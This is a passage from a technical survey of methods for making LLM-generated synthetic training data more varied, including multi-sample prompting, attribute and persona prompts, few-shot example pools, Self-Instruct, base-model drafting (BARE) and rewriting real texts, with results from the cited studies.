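The probabilities helped slightly in the system prompt and hurt in the user's message. For GPT-4o, moving the same request between the two changed the result more than adding probabilities did. A developer who tried only one wording could easily reach the wrong conclusion about either technique.

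The two groups also measured different things. Liu and colleagues asked for lists of any length and scored the quality of distinct answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked for five items and mostly scored the distance between them. Even in Zhang and colleagues' results, the advantage of verbalized sampling over a plain list varies by model. On poems, the list scored 26.8 and verbalized sampling 26.0 with OpenAI's o3, while with GPT-4.1 the list scored 10.6 and verbalized sampling 15.2.

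The list therefore seems the more dependable part of the method. Stated probabilities use a few extra tokens per item and sometimes add variety, so they are worth testing on a few hundred items before a full run.

### Repetition between calls

One way to reduce repeats between calls is to make fewer calls and ask for more items in each. El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025) call this *multi-sample prompting* in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*. They tested it on software requirements, which are short statements of what a program must do. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, wrote 500 requirements per label for four classification tasks, with either one or 20 in each call. They then trained BERT classifiers on the generated requirements and tested them on real ones.

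With 20 items per call, phrases recurred across the dataset 25 to 28 per cent less often, and the average similarity between items fell by 22 to 28 per cent. The table gives each classifier's weighted F1, an average that counts each class in proportion to its size.

| Task | One item per call | 20 items per call | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security or not | 0.325 | 0.763 | 0.685 |
| Quality requirement or not | 0.430 | 0.590 | 0.688 |
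| Functional or not | 0.365 | 0.425 | 0.845 |
| Six kinds of defect | 0.414 | 0.526 | 0.372 |

The large gain on security, 43.8 points, starts from a classifier that had failed. Answering "not security" every time would score about 0.49. On the functional task, even the classifier trained with 20 items per call scored below a constant guess, which would get about 0.47. The two prompts also differed in wording as well as in the number of items. Still, scores were higher with 20 items per call on all four tasks, and the method cuts the number of calls by 95 per cent.

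The synthetic data beat the real data on the two tasks with the fewest real examples. The defect dataset had 131 real requirements, unevenly spread over six classes, compared with 3,000 balanced synthetic ones.

El-Hajjami and Salinesi also let a program rewrite the prompt. One copy of the model generated a batch, another criticised it, and the program kept the prompt that produced the greatest average distance between items. The new prompts reduced repeated phrases further but barely changed the average similarity in meaning, which was the target. F1 rose from 0.425 to 0.750 on the functional task and by 1.9 points on quality, but fell by 4.5 points on security and 7.8 on defects. A program that optimises only for variety may discard the features that separate one class from another.

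With 20 items per call, a dataset of thousands still needs hundreds of separate calls. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (Lingo and Chhajer, 2026) measured repetition over 200 calls of five items each with GPT-5 mini, whose interface offered no temperature setting. The prompts asked for sustainable packaging ideas, exam questions or creative writing prompts. An item from the last 50 calls counted as a repeat if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 to that of an item from the first 50. With a fixed prompt, repeats made up an average of 5.6 per cent of packaging ideas over three runs. In single runs, they made up 8.4 per cent of writing prompts and 34 per cent of exam questions.

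Their remedy, *Dynamic Context Evolution*, gives separate calls a shared memory:

1. The model states how likely another model would be to produce each idea, and the program discards ideas with a probability of 0.10 or more.
2. The program embeds each remaining idea and rejects it if its similarity to any stored idea exceeds 0.85. "Smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel" share no words, but this step treats them as the same idea.
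3. Before the next call, the program rebuilds the prompt. It lists the ten latest ideas, five from overcrowded areas, and the number of ideas in each category. It also adds one of four rotating instructions, such as to fill neglected categories or to imagine packaging by someone from the aerospace industry.

The whole process costs about 50 cents per 1,000 candidate ideas, and it brought the share of repeats to zero in all three subjects. This was almost guaranteed, because the program had already rejected anything above the same similarity threshold. The second step alone also gave zero. When Lingo and Chhajer remeasured one run with a different embedding model, the fixed prompt's share of repeats was only 0.8 per cent.

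The number of clusters in the packaging ideas is more informative. The full method gave 17 or 18 clusters in each of three runs, while the fixed prompt gave 2, 14 and 17. Rejecting near-copies without rebuilding the prompt gave 9 in a single run, and rebuilding the prompt without any filter gave 17. Rebuilding the prompt therefore probably contributes most of the breadth. However, this result depends on how the algorithm defines a cluster. When groups as small as three ideas counted, the fixed prompt averaged 33 clusters and the full method averaged 20.

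The first step, which borrows from verbalized sampling, has the weakest support. Lingo and Chhajer checked whether ideas with high stated probabilities were closer to the average of all ideas, as typical ideas should be. The correlation was only −0.065. The filter would have rejected 852 of 1,000 ideas from the fixed prompt, yet 950 ideas passed every filter when the prompt asked for probabilities below 0.10. The model may have produced more unusual ideas or only stated lower probabilities.

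Rebuilding the prompt also reduces wasted calls when the generator is more repetitive. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the program rejected 30 per cent of ideas as near-copies when the prompt stayed fixed, and 11 per cent when it changed. One of the rotating instructions became less useful as the run went on, because the model invented 707 category names for 950 ideas and nearly every category looked neglected.

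Lingo and Chhajer also trained a classifier to predict the generator's own category names, using up to five categories per subject. Weighted F1 was slightly higher with Dynamic Context Evolution than with the fixed prompt on packaging (19.3 against 17.1 per cent) and writing prompts (14.2 against 13.2), but much lower on exam questions (12.7 against 83.8). Dynamic Context Evolution had produced only 54 training questions in the exam categories used, compared with 355 from the fixed prompt.

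These tests used held-out items from the same synthetic dataset, not real exam questions. This favours a repetitive dataset, because near-copies of its training questions turn up in its test set. But the strict similarity limit did leave too few examples. When Lingo and Chhajer raised it to 0.90, the number of training questions grew to 164 and F1 rose to 44.9 per cent. Since candidates cost so little, a developer can also keep the strict limit and generate more until each class has enough examples.

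## Assigning topics, attributes and personas

A developer who wants varied film reviews can list the ways in which reviews differ, pick a value for each at random, and put the combination in the prompt. This lets the developer control what varies, whereas a prompt that only requests variety leaves that to the model.

| Attribute | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | plot, acting, music, ending and six others | 10 |
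| Length | one sentence, 30 words, 60 words, 100 words | 4 |
| Style | plain, chatty, formal, joking, list of points | 5 |
| Speaker | teenager, parent, retired projectionist | 3 |

This gives 10 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 600 prompts for the label "positive". One of them asks for a 30-word positive review of the music, in a chatty style, by a retired projectionist. A set of 3,461 positive reviews then uses each prompt about six times, instead of repeating one plain request 3,461 times. The program picks the values at random, so the language model's preference for certain topics no longer matters.

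The 600 prompts can still share one tone. Let *Y* be some feature of a review, such as its enthusiasm on a scale from 0 to 10, and let *a* be the combination in the prompt. The variance of *Y* over the whole dataset has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid a]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid a)\big]$$

The first part is the variance between the averages for different combinations, and the second is the variance among reviews with the same combination. Suppose the reviews for each of the 600 combinations have an average enthusiasm of 9 and a variance of 0.25. The first part is then zero, and the total is 0.25, the same as for a single prompt. If the developer adds an attribute for strength of feeling, with the values 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the generator follows it, the first part rises to 1.25.

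In *Synonymix* (2026), a language model wrote life stories for invented people. The facts differed, but several stories contained the same fluorescent lamp and kitchen floor, and verbalized sampling didn't remove the shared style. El-Hajjami and Salinesi also found repetition when they generated software requirements. They used 72 combinations of domain, source, format and level of detail, with about seven requirements per class for each combination. Asking for 20 items per call still cut repeated phrases by at least a quarter, so varying the attributes had left plenty of repetition.

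### AttrPrompt

Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, tested assigned attributes on classification by topic, under the name *AttrPrompt*. Their generator was gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. For articles from the *New York Times*, the procedure was as follows:

1. They asked ChatGPT which attributes would make news on a given topic diverse. From its suggestions they kept subtopic, location, writing style and length.
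2. They asked it for possible values and selected good ones. Each class got ten subtopics of its own, and all classes shared six continents, five styles and two lengths, which makes 600 combinations per class.
3. They removed ambiguous subtopics. ChatGPT named the five classes most similar to each class, and then judged whether each subtopic also fitted one of those. The effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers, for example, fits both "economy" and "international business".
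4. For each article, the program drew a combination at random and put it in the prompt.

They did the same for Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each dataset they generated as many items as the real training set contained, trained BERT on them, and tested it on real texts. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | Classes | Simple prompt | Attributes, unfiltered | Attributes, filtered | Real data |
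|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 26 | 76.2 | 80.9 | 82.3 | 81.0 |
| Amazon | 23 | 57.0 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 81.1 |
| Reddit | 45 | 53.8 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 83.4 |
| StackExchange | 50 | 41.3 | 44.8 | 47.4 | 63.3 |

Putting attributes in the prompt raised scores by 6 to 9 points over a simple prompt that named only the class, and the filter accounted for 1 to 4 of those points. On three of the four datasets, classifiers trained on synthetic data still scored 15 to 20 points below those trained on real data. The news classifier trained on synthetic articles had a higher F1 than the one trained on real articles, but lower accuracy (81.3 against 83.8 per cent). This is probably because the synthetic set had the same number of articles in each class, while the largest class in the real set had 357 times as many as the smallest.

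Generating a thousand items cost 0.84 to 1.05 dollars with attributes and 0.65 to 0.77 dollars without. But with attributes, 5 per cent of the budget was enough to match the results of simple prompts at the full budget. For the news data, that works out at about 330 articles with attributes, or 13 per class, doing as well as 9,000 from simple prompts. These prices do not include the time people spent choosing attributes.

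Further tests support the view that variety caused the gain. The classifier usually got worse when Yu and colleagues fixed one attribute at a single value and left the others random, and it got much worse when they fixed every attribute at the value that had done best individually. Raising the temperature of the simple prompt from 1 to 2 added only about one point on the news data, compared with six from using attributes.

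The gains varied more on tasks with few classes. With 6,000 generated examples, accuracy rose from 79.4 to 83.6 per cent on the film review sentences of SST-2, and from 74.3 to 82.7 per cent on news sorted into four classes. On longer film reviews from IMDB it rose by only 0.3 points.

The generated text became more varied mainly within each class. On Reddit, the average similarity between two posts in the same class fell from 0.82 to 0.47, compared with 0.26 for real posts. But on the news data, articles from different classes became more alike, and the average similarity over the whole set rose from 0.135 to 0.182. A plausible cause is that all 26 classes shared the same continents, styles and lengths. The vocabulary of the news set hardly grew, from 20,600 words to 21,400, while the real articles used 70,800.

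Attributes also changed which places the articles covered. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the continent an article was about. It assigned 68 per cent of the articles generated from simple prompts to North America and 0.69 per cent to Africa. When the prompt named a continent, ChatGPT complied in 96 per cent of a hand-checked sample. With attributes, the "federal budget" class contained articles on Germany, Mexico and Japan, whereas the real examples Yu and colleagues print concern Detroit's debts and the US Postal Service. Spreading articles evenly across continents removed the generator's bias, but it also made the data less like the *New York Times*, whose real articles are mostly about North America.

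### Required words and first letters

An attribute can also be a word that the text must contain. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) wanted millions of stories simple enough for a three-year-old to train very small language models. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote very repetitive stories even at a high temperature. So they collected about 1,500 basic words, drew one verb, one noun and one adjective for each story, and required the model to use all three. They also drew random features for the stories, such as a dialogue or a bad ending. If the list has equal numbers of verbs, nouns and adjectives, there are 500³, or 125 million, possible combinations of words.

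One sample prompt required the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" and a bad ending, and the generator wrote about a roof that falls in on a girl's decorations during a storm. Requiring three unrelated words forces an unusual plot but not an unusual opening. This story begins "Once upon a time", as do most of the other stories.

Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, built a less repetitive successor to TinyStories. They assigned each story a topic, theme, style and narrative feature. They also specified the part of speech and first letter of each story's opening word, using letter frequencies from a reference corpus, so that stories would diverge from the first token. The most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories, "took a deep breath", occurs in 7.5 per cent of the stories, compared with 59 per cent for "once upon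 a time" in TinyStories.

The newer stories also have stock phrases. The 20 most common include "felt a spark of", "felt a rush of", "felt the weight of" and "felt a sense of". Finke and colleagues also asked a language model to guess the assigned values from 200 stories. It identified the topic 49 per cent of the time, the theme 22.5 per cent and the style 14.5 per cent, all better than chance. This is consistent with generators following an assigned topic more visibly than an assigned style, though the judge may be poor at identifying styles. Different models generated the two datasets, so the prompts may not explain the whole improvement.

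### Personas

A *persona* is a short description of a person that combines several attributes. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) presents Persona Hub, a collection of a billion personas. According to The Decoder, some came from web texts and others from relationships with existing personas. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 64.9 per cent on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, after training on 1.07 million problems written with personas, according to the summary *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation*. That score doesn't separate the effect of the personas from the effect of the extra problems.

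Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested the effect of personas separately in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*. They had two models answer 100 creative writing prompts as each of 100 personas from Persona Hub. They repeated this with each persona cut to its first clause, so that a PR manager with a detailed specialism became "a PR manager". Some prompts also limited the answer to about the length of the human answer. The table gives their n-gram score, where higher means more varied wording. Human answers scored 3.03.

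| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.87 | 3.15 |
| Short persona | 2.85 | 3.23 |
| Detailed persona | 2.84 | 3.26 |
| No persona, length limit | 3.08 | 3.32 |
| Detailed persona, length limit | 3.08 | 3.38 |

By this measure, personas made DeepSeek's wording a little more varied and Llama's no more varied, and detailed personas did almost no better than short ones. For both models, a length limit increased variety more than a persona did. Answers to the same prompt from the short and detailed versions had an average embedding similarity of 0.79, which Kambhatla and colleagues read as high overlap in content. This is weaker evidence of overlap than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.7, with another embedding model, between answers that expressed different ideas. The wording scores also compared answers to 100 different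 prompts, whereas a developer collecting film reviews would need to know how much 100 answers to one prompt vary.

Personas greatly change the content of answers to opinion questions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared people's survey answers with those of two models given the same people's profiles, and reports how much of the variance in the answers the profile predicts. The table gives all values in units of the human variance, and the last two columns are approximations calculated from the published shares.

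| Answers from | Predicted by the profile | Not predicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

These columns are the two parts of the variance formula. Gemini's total variance is close to the human total, so a check of overall variety would mostly miss the problem. But people's answers vary far more within a profile than Gemini's do. A second answer from the same persona therefore adds little variety, and a dataset built this way exaggerates how well a person's background predicts their views.

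In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of personas on training data. Six generators wrote queries for a British car marketplace from structured requests that specified details such as a make, a price limit and a maximum mileage. The researchers then trained a small model to turn queries back into requests and tested it on 1,214 queries written by people.

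| Addition to the plain prompt | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0 |
| Sentence form (such as noun phrase or question) | 76.9 |
| Suggested adjectives | 77.7 |
| Personality traits | 78.0 |
| Demographic profile | 79.2 |
| Personality, adjectives and sentence form | 79.6 |

Adding personality traits to the prompts raised F1 by 1.1 to 2.1 points in all four comparisons, although the share of distinct word pairs barely changed. Ventirozos and colleagues call the effect on wording a "lexical nudge". The model was trained on more phrasings of the same request. However, the prompts with traits were longer and had no control of the same length, so some of the gain may come from the extra instructions.

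Adding sentence form to the prompt brought the most variety and was the only addition that consistently made the queries more like real ones, which have a median length of three words. It did so partly by dropping small words, which can change the meaning, as when "under £5,000" loses "under". Among the queries that every trained model got wrong, a panel of language models judged 42 per cent unfaithful to the request when the prompt used all three additions, and 28 per cent when it used personality alone. Demographic profiles also added details that were not in the request. When a request gave no place or price, Gemini 3.1 took both from the persona and asked for the "cheapest" Volvo near Doncaster.

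Personas usually describe who someone is but not how they type. *PersonaFactory* (2026) therefore treats typing errors, capitalization and switching between languages as separate attributes.

### Several generators with assigned aspects

Using several generators adds variety to the extent that they differ from one another. Suppose *K* models each write an equal share of a dataset. Two randomly chosen items come from the same model with probability 1/*K*, so the average distance between items is

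$$\delta_K = \delta_{\text{across}} - \frac{\delta_{\text{across}} - \delta_{\text{within}}}{K}$$

If the distance is 0.20 within each model and 0.30 across models, the average distance is 0.25 for two models, 0.28 for five and 0.293 for fifteen, so most of the gain comes from the first few models.

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, found this pattern in comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos. They used 35 models from nine providers, up to about 15 per video. They also found that models from the same provider resemble each other more than models from different providers do. For the attributes they used *aspects*, the kinds of comment people had left on each video, which they found by clustering the real comments. For a phone review, one aspect might be technical comparisons and another might be short in-jokes.

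One model with aspects produced comments nearly as varied in meaning as those from many models with aspects, and more varied than those from many models without them. Varying the sampling settings of a single model made no significant difference. Of the synthetic sets, the one from many models without aspects had the widest spread of sentiment, emotion, humour, sarcasm and similar features, but its mix of these features was less like that of human comments. Human comments were the most varied throughout, and the synthetic sets lost variety faster as the number of comments per video grew.

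The effect on a trained model was slight. A BERT classifier for seven emotion classes had a macro-F1 of 0.64 when trained on human comments, 0.63 on comments from one model, 0.62 on comments from many models, and 0.64 on comments from either kind of aspect prompt. The aspects came from real comments, so the method relied on knowledge that a developer may not have. In a smaller test on newer videos, a language model proposed the aspects from the video's description and transcript, and the gap in variety between generated and human comments stayed about the same.

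### Sampling the plan of a conversation

In a conversation, the order of events matters as well as the topic, and there are too many possible orders to list. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026) uses a *generative flow network*, a model that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. The network builds a sequence of moves for a tutoring session, such as a student's confusion followed by a hint. A language model then writes a line for each move.

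If three sequences have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, reinforcement learning tends to settle on the first. A flow network should produce them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. Because there is only one way to build a given sequence *x*, the training loss reduces to

$$\big(\log Z + \log P(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2$$

where *P* is the network's probability for the sequence, *R* the reward and *Z* a learned constant. The loss is zero for every sequence only if *P*(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*. The reward is higher for sequences that resemble real sessions as a whole and in their steps from one move to the next.

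Asthana and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on the same reward, and with a language model that wrote whole conversations from real examples and a scenario resampled from real sessions. The table shows results on mathematics tutoring with GPT-5.6 Terra as the writer. Coverage is how fully the generated sessions span the real ones. The last column is the macro-F1 of a classifier that predicts whether the student's confusion was resolved.

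| Source of conversations | Coverage | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with scenarios | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Flow network | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Real sessions | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Assigned scenarios alone covered very little of the real range. On a second label, whether the student had a breakthrough, the flow network scored 0.72 and scenarios scored 0.71. On a third, drift off the subject, classifiers trained on any of the synthetic datasets did little better than always giving the more common answer. The flow network also needs real data, in this case 2,500 tutoring sessions with every move labelled, and most developers who turn to synthetic data don't have that.

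### What the list omits and how to weight it

A hand-made list contains only what its author thought of. Asthana and colleagues raise this objection to lists of personas and scenarios, since designers are least likely to foresee the rare and difficult cases that would help a trained model most. A developer who lists irony, exaggeration and mock praise as kinds of sarcasm will get no examples of any other kind. Asking a language model to propose the list, as Yu and colleagues did, saves work, but its suggestions may be as typical as the rest of its output.

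Drawing every value with equal probability, the usual practice, also over-represents rare values. If 1 per cent of real positive reviews are about sound editing, an even draw over ten topics makes it the topic of 346 out of 3,461 generated reviews, ten times too many. Independent draws also produce combinations that rarely occur, such as a formal essay by a teenager on a film's sound mix. *MatrAIx* (2026), which holds 8.3 billion persona records, uses compatibility rules to exclude conflicting values. Ventirozos and colleagues blocked prestige adjectives for cars that aren't luxury models.

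When real frequencies are available, the program can sample from them. Ventirozos and colleagues weighted their sentence forms using a study of real web searches. The Nemotron personas, described in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), follow census and administrative statistics. The developers of Olmo 3 Think used these personas for about 220,000 training records in each of their imitation datasets. But frequencies are hard to find for most attributes, and those of rare attributes are hard to estimate from a small sample, since only about two in 200 real reviews would mention sound editing.

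Sampling evenly is still better when rare cases matter more than typical ones. *Persona Generators* (2026) aims to cover the whole range of opinions so that developers can test products on unusual users. It warns that this also brings out hostile personas that post-training normally suppresses. In Yu and colleagues' news data, the evenly balanced synthetic set did better than real articles on the four classes with the fewest real examples. To get the coverage without the distorted frequencies, developers can generate evenly, then weight each item in training by its category's real share divided by its synthetic share. A review about sound editing would then get a tenth of its normal weight.

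## Grounding generation in real examples

*Grounding* ties each generated item to a real text, which can supply topics and styles that a hand-made list omits. A real film review combines a subject, a tone, a length and perhaps some typos, and a random sample of reviews contains each kind of review about as often as people write it. The generator can imitate the real text, rewrite it or take facts from it. With enough real texts, the developer can also fine-tune the generator on them.

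### A few real examples in each prompt

In the simplest version, a program keeps a pool of real labelled items, draws a few at random for every call and puts them in the prompt. The random draw gives each call a different context, and the real items introduce topics and phrasing that the model would rarely produce on its own.

Chung and colleagues usually started from a pool of 18 real items. The number of ways to choose three items from 18 is

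$$\binom{18}{3} = \frac{18 \times 17 \times 16}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 816$$

These 816 prompts produce fewer than 816 kinds of review because they reuse the same 18 real reviews. Two sets of three drawn at random share at least one example 44 per cent of the time, and each real review appears in one prompt out of six. If every generated review takes its topic from one of its three examples, the 816 prompts together yield at most 18 topics. If the generator copies only the format of the examples, it may choose its usual topic every time.

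A small pool also leaves out many kinds of review. A kind that makes up 5 per cent of real reviews will be missing from about 40 per cent of random pools of 18 reviews (0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40), but from fewer than 1 per cent of pools of 100.

Examples in the prompt can also make the output less varied. Nadăs and colleagues point out that even a single example can anchor the style. Several examples encourage the generator to repeat their patterns, and using the same three in every call biases all the outputs toward the same style and patterns.

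Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) found in *BARE* that drawing fresh examples for each call doesn't always help with GPT-4o. They measured the average cosine similarity between generated items, so lower numbers mean more variety.

| Prompt | Emails for a spam filter | School mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Same three examples in every call | 0.574 | 0.427 |
| Fresh examples from a larger pool | 0.511 | 0.463 |
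| Several items per call | 0.363 | 0.347 |

Fresh examples made the emails more varied and the mathematics problems slightly less varied. Asking for several items in one call worked better for both.

The size of the pool of real examples had a clearer effect. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 write 1,000 problems in the style of GSM8K, with three examples drawn at random from the pool in each prompt. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on those problems. As the pool grew from 3 to 3,000 real problems, the trained model's accuracy rose from 17.8 to 33.4 per cent, and most of that gain came before the pool reached about 100.

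### Pools that are too narrow

Generating more items does not make up for a narrow pool of real examples. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* by having GPT-4.1 write variants of GSM8K problems. They used between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the real training problems as seeds and kept the size of the final dataset nearly constant, so each seed had 999 variants at 0.1 per cent and nine at 10 per cent.

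They scored each dataset against a reference set that contained one variant of every real problem. Let *N* be the average distance from a generated item to its nearest reference item. Let *W* be the smallest average distance the generated items would have to move to reproduce the whole reference set, and let κ be the average distance between two randomly drawn reference items. The scores are then

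$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-N/\kappa}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W-N)/\kappa}$$

Suppose the reference set is the earlier stock rave and stock pan, each with a reworded copy, placed on a line with the raves at 0 and 0.1 and the pans at 1.0 and 1.1. A generator that writes only raves might produce two items at 0 and two at 0.1. Each lies exactly on a real item, so fidelity is 1. But half of the items would have to move a long way to cover the pans, so *W* is 0.5, κ is 0.525 and diversity is 0.39. An exact copy of the reference set would score 1 on both fidelity and diversity.

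The diversity score is misleading when fidelity is low. For example, four identical items at 0.55, where no real item exists, score 0.42 for fidelity but 0.91 for diversity. This did not invalidate the experiment, because fidelity was similar for all the datasets.

Across the seven datasets, the diversity score correlated at 0.973 with the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on each. The number of real problems drove both, so the correlation shows that a wider pool helps but is weaker evidence that diversity itself does. A model trained on the reference set also did better than one trained on the real problems themselves. GPT-5 wrote the step-by-step solutions in the reference set, which may account for part of that advantage.

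Havrilla and colleagues observe that many methods get their variety from a large seed dataset. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues give two examples, one with 80,000 code snippets and one with more than 500,000 passages of text. A developer who could easily collect that much relevant text would have less need for synthetic data.

### Letting the pool grow

A small pool of examples can also grow by taking in generated items. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used this approach with base GPT-3 to produce the kind of instructions people give an assistant, together with answers.

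1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked instance.
2. For every call, the program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated earlier, and the generator wrote new ones.
3. The generator then wrote inputs and outputs for each new instruction. For classification tasks it chose the label first and then wrote an input to match. When it wrote the input first, it tended to favour one label, for example by writing mostly grammatical sentences for a task about detecting grammar errors.
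4. A new instruction entered the pool only if its similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. The measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

The 175 tasks grew into 52,445 instructions. An expert checked 200 of them, each with one instance, and found that 92 per cent described a valid task but only 58 per cent had a correct output. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-written data.

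Including six human-written instructions and two generated ones in each prompt limits drift. By the end of the run, human-written tasks made up only 0.3 per cent of the pool. If the program had drawn all eight examples at random, about 97 per cent of the last prompts would have contained no human-written task. The generator would mostly have been imitating its own output, much as successive models learn from earlier ones in model collapse.

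The mix of subjects in a pool can drift even if the generator isn't biased toward any of them. Suppose a pool starts with nine reviews about acting and nine about plot, and each new review copies the subject of a random review in the pool and is then added to it. A subject that gets ahead by chance is copied more often, so early imbalances persist. After thousands of additions, acting reviews still make up 50 per cent of the pool on average across runs, but in any one run their share typically ends up between about 28 and 72 per cent. A generator biased toward one subject would push the share further in that direction.

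Keeping most examples human-written reduces drift but also ties the output to the original 175 tasks. The similarity filter doesn't widen the range much, because it compares only words. "Write a letter of apology to a friend" and "Compose a note telling a pal you are sorry" share only the word "a", so the filter would accept both. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) extends Self-Instruct by assigning topics. The generator proposes topics, the program removes duplicates, and the generator then writes instructions for each one left.

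### Drafting with a base model

Post-training narrows a model's output, so a base model is a natural source of variety. Its weakness is that it follows instructions poorly. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues' method, *BARE* (short for Base-Refine), divides the work between two models:

1. A base model reads three real examples and writes a new item in the same format. Its prompt never changes, so the variety comes from the model's own probabilities.
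2. An instruction-tuned model improves each draft separately. The prompt tells it to correct errors and remove ambiguities without changing the theme.

In one draft, 45 pupils were going on a trip in buses that hold 23 each. The base model answered one bus, with the other 22 pupils travelling in a school van that the question had not mentioned. The refining model added that the school had no van and changed the answer to two buses.

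The base version of Llama 3.1 wrote more varied mathematics problems than the instruction-tuned version, even though its temperature was lower (0.7 against 1.0). The average similarity was 0.313 for the base version and 0.421 for the instruction-tuned version. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues then trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 1,000 problems from each source and tested it on 500 GSM8K problems.

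| Source of the training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 21.8% |
| Instruction-tuned Llama | 17.8% |
| Base Llama | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% |
| Real GSM8K problems | 26.6% |
| Instruction-tuned Llama, refined by instruction-tuned Llama | 25.4% |
| Base Llama, refined by instruction-tuned Llama (BARE) | 29.8% |
| Instruction-tuned Llama, refined by GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Base Llama, refined by GPT-4o (BARE) | 35.8% |

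Training on problems from the base model gave 22.5 per cent accuracy, against 17.8 per cent for problems from the instruction-tuned model. With 500 test questions, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap could partly be chance. The base model's problems left accuracy about the same as before training, while the instruction-tuned model's problems lowered it.

Refinement raised accuracy more than the choice of drafting model did. Refining the instruction-tuned model's own drafts added 7.6 points, and replacing those drafts with base-model drafts added another 4.4. With GPT-4o as the refiner, base-model drafts added 5 points. Refinement left the similarity between problems almost unchanged, so a refiner can apparently repair a dataset without reducing its variety, but can't add variety that the drafts lack.

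Base models generate more varied data than instruction-tuned models, but the quality is lower. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues measured quality by showing GPT-4o one generated item among three real ones and asking it to pick out the generated one. Random guessing would fail 75 per cent of the time. On mathematics problems, GPT-4o failed 44 per cent of the time when the base model had written the item and 51 per cent when the instruction-tuned model had. On medical questions, the rates were 31 and 73 per cent. The test favours typical items, however, because an unusual real item can look more suspicious than an ordinary generated one.

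Base models can also copy from their examples. On a task about predicting the output of programs, the base model repeated phrases from its three examples, and its items were more alike than the instruction-tuned model's (similarity of 0.468 against 0.389). On that task and on questions about Wikipedia articles, BARE with the larger Llama models did slightly worse than the instruction-tuned model alone. Using GPT-4o, a stronger model, as the refiner gave better results on both tasks.

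BARE is most useful to a developer who has only a handful of real examples, because its advantage over ordinary few-shot prompting disappeared at a pool of about 100. It also requires a base model, and companies often release only the post-trained version of their strongest models.

### Rewriting real texts

A generator can also rewrite a whole real text to meet a requirement, such as fitting a given label. Each generated item then takes its subject from a different text, so the dataset covers as wide a range of subjects as the source texts.

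Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, tested how much variety survives this process. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from a notoriously offensive section of the web forum 4chan to remove the offensive content. For comparison, the same model wrote 100,000 conversations from a plain prompt.

In samples of 10,000 items from each dataset, the average overlap in word pairs was 0.0037 for the original messages, 0.0038 for the rewritten ones and 0.012 for the conversations written from the prompt. The rewritten messages also differed slightly more from one another in meaning than the originals did. Only the prompted conversations formed several dense clusters. The comparison favors rewriting, because the prompted conversations came from one generic prompt with none of the usual techniques for increasing variety.

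Changing a review's label from negative to positive usually means replacing its opinions as well as removing its insults. The generator may replace those opinions with its usual praise, and the rewritten reviews would then sound equally enthusiastic even though their subjects vary.

A partial approach is to give the generator the opening of a real text and let it write the rest. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) does this with short professional biographies. On average, 91.9 per cent of the final text is synthetic with a 5-token opening and 38.2 per cent with a 50-token opening. A longer opening keeps more of the variety of real text but gives the generator less room to make the text fit its label.

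The reverse approach keeps the real text unchanged and has the model supply what is missing. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) took passages from the web, had a model write the instruction that each passage would answer, and kept only the best pairs. For a classifier, the equivalent is to have a model label real reviews. This is a good first option for a developer with plenty of unlabelled reviews, because it keeps all of their variety and leaves only the accuracy of the labels to check.

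### Retrieving a document for every item

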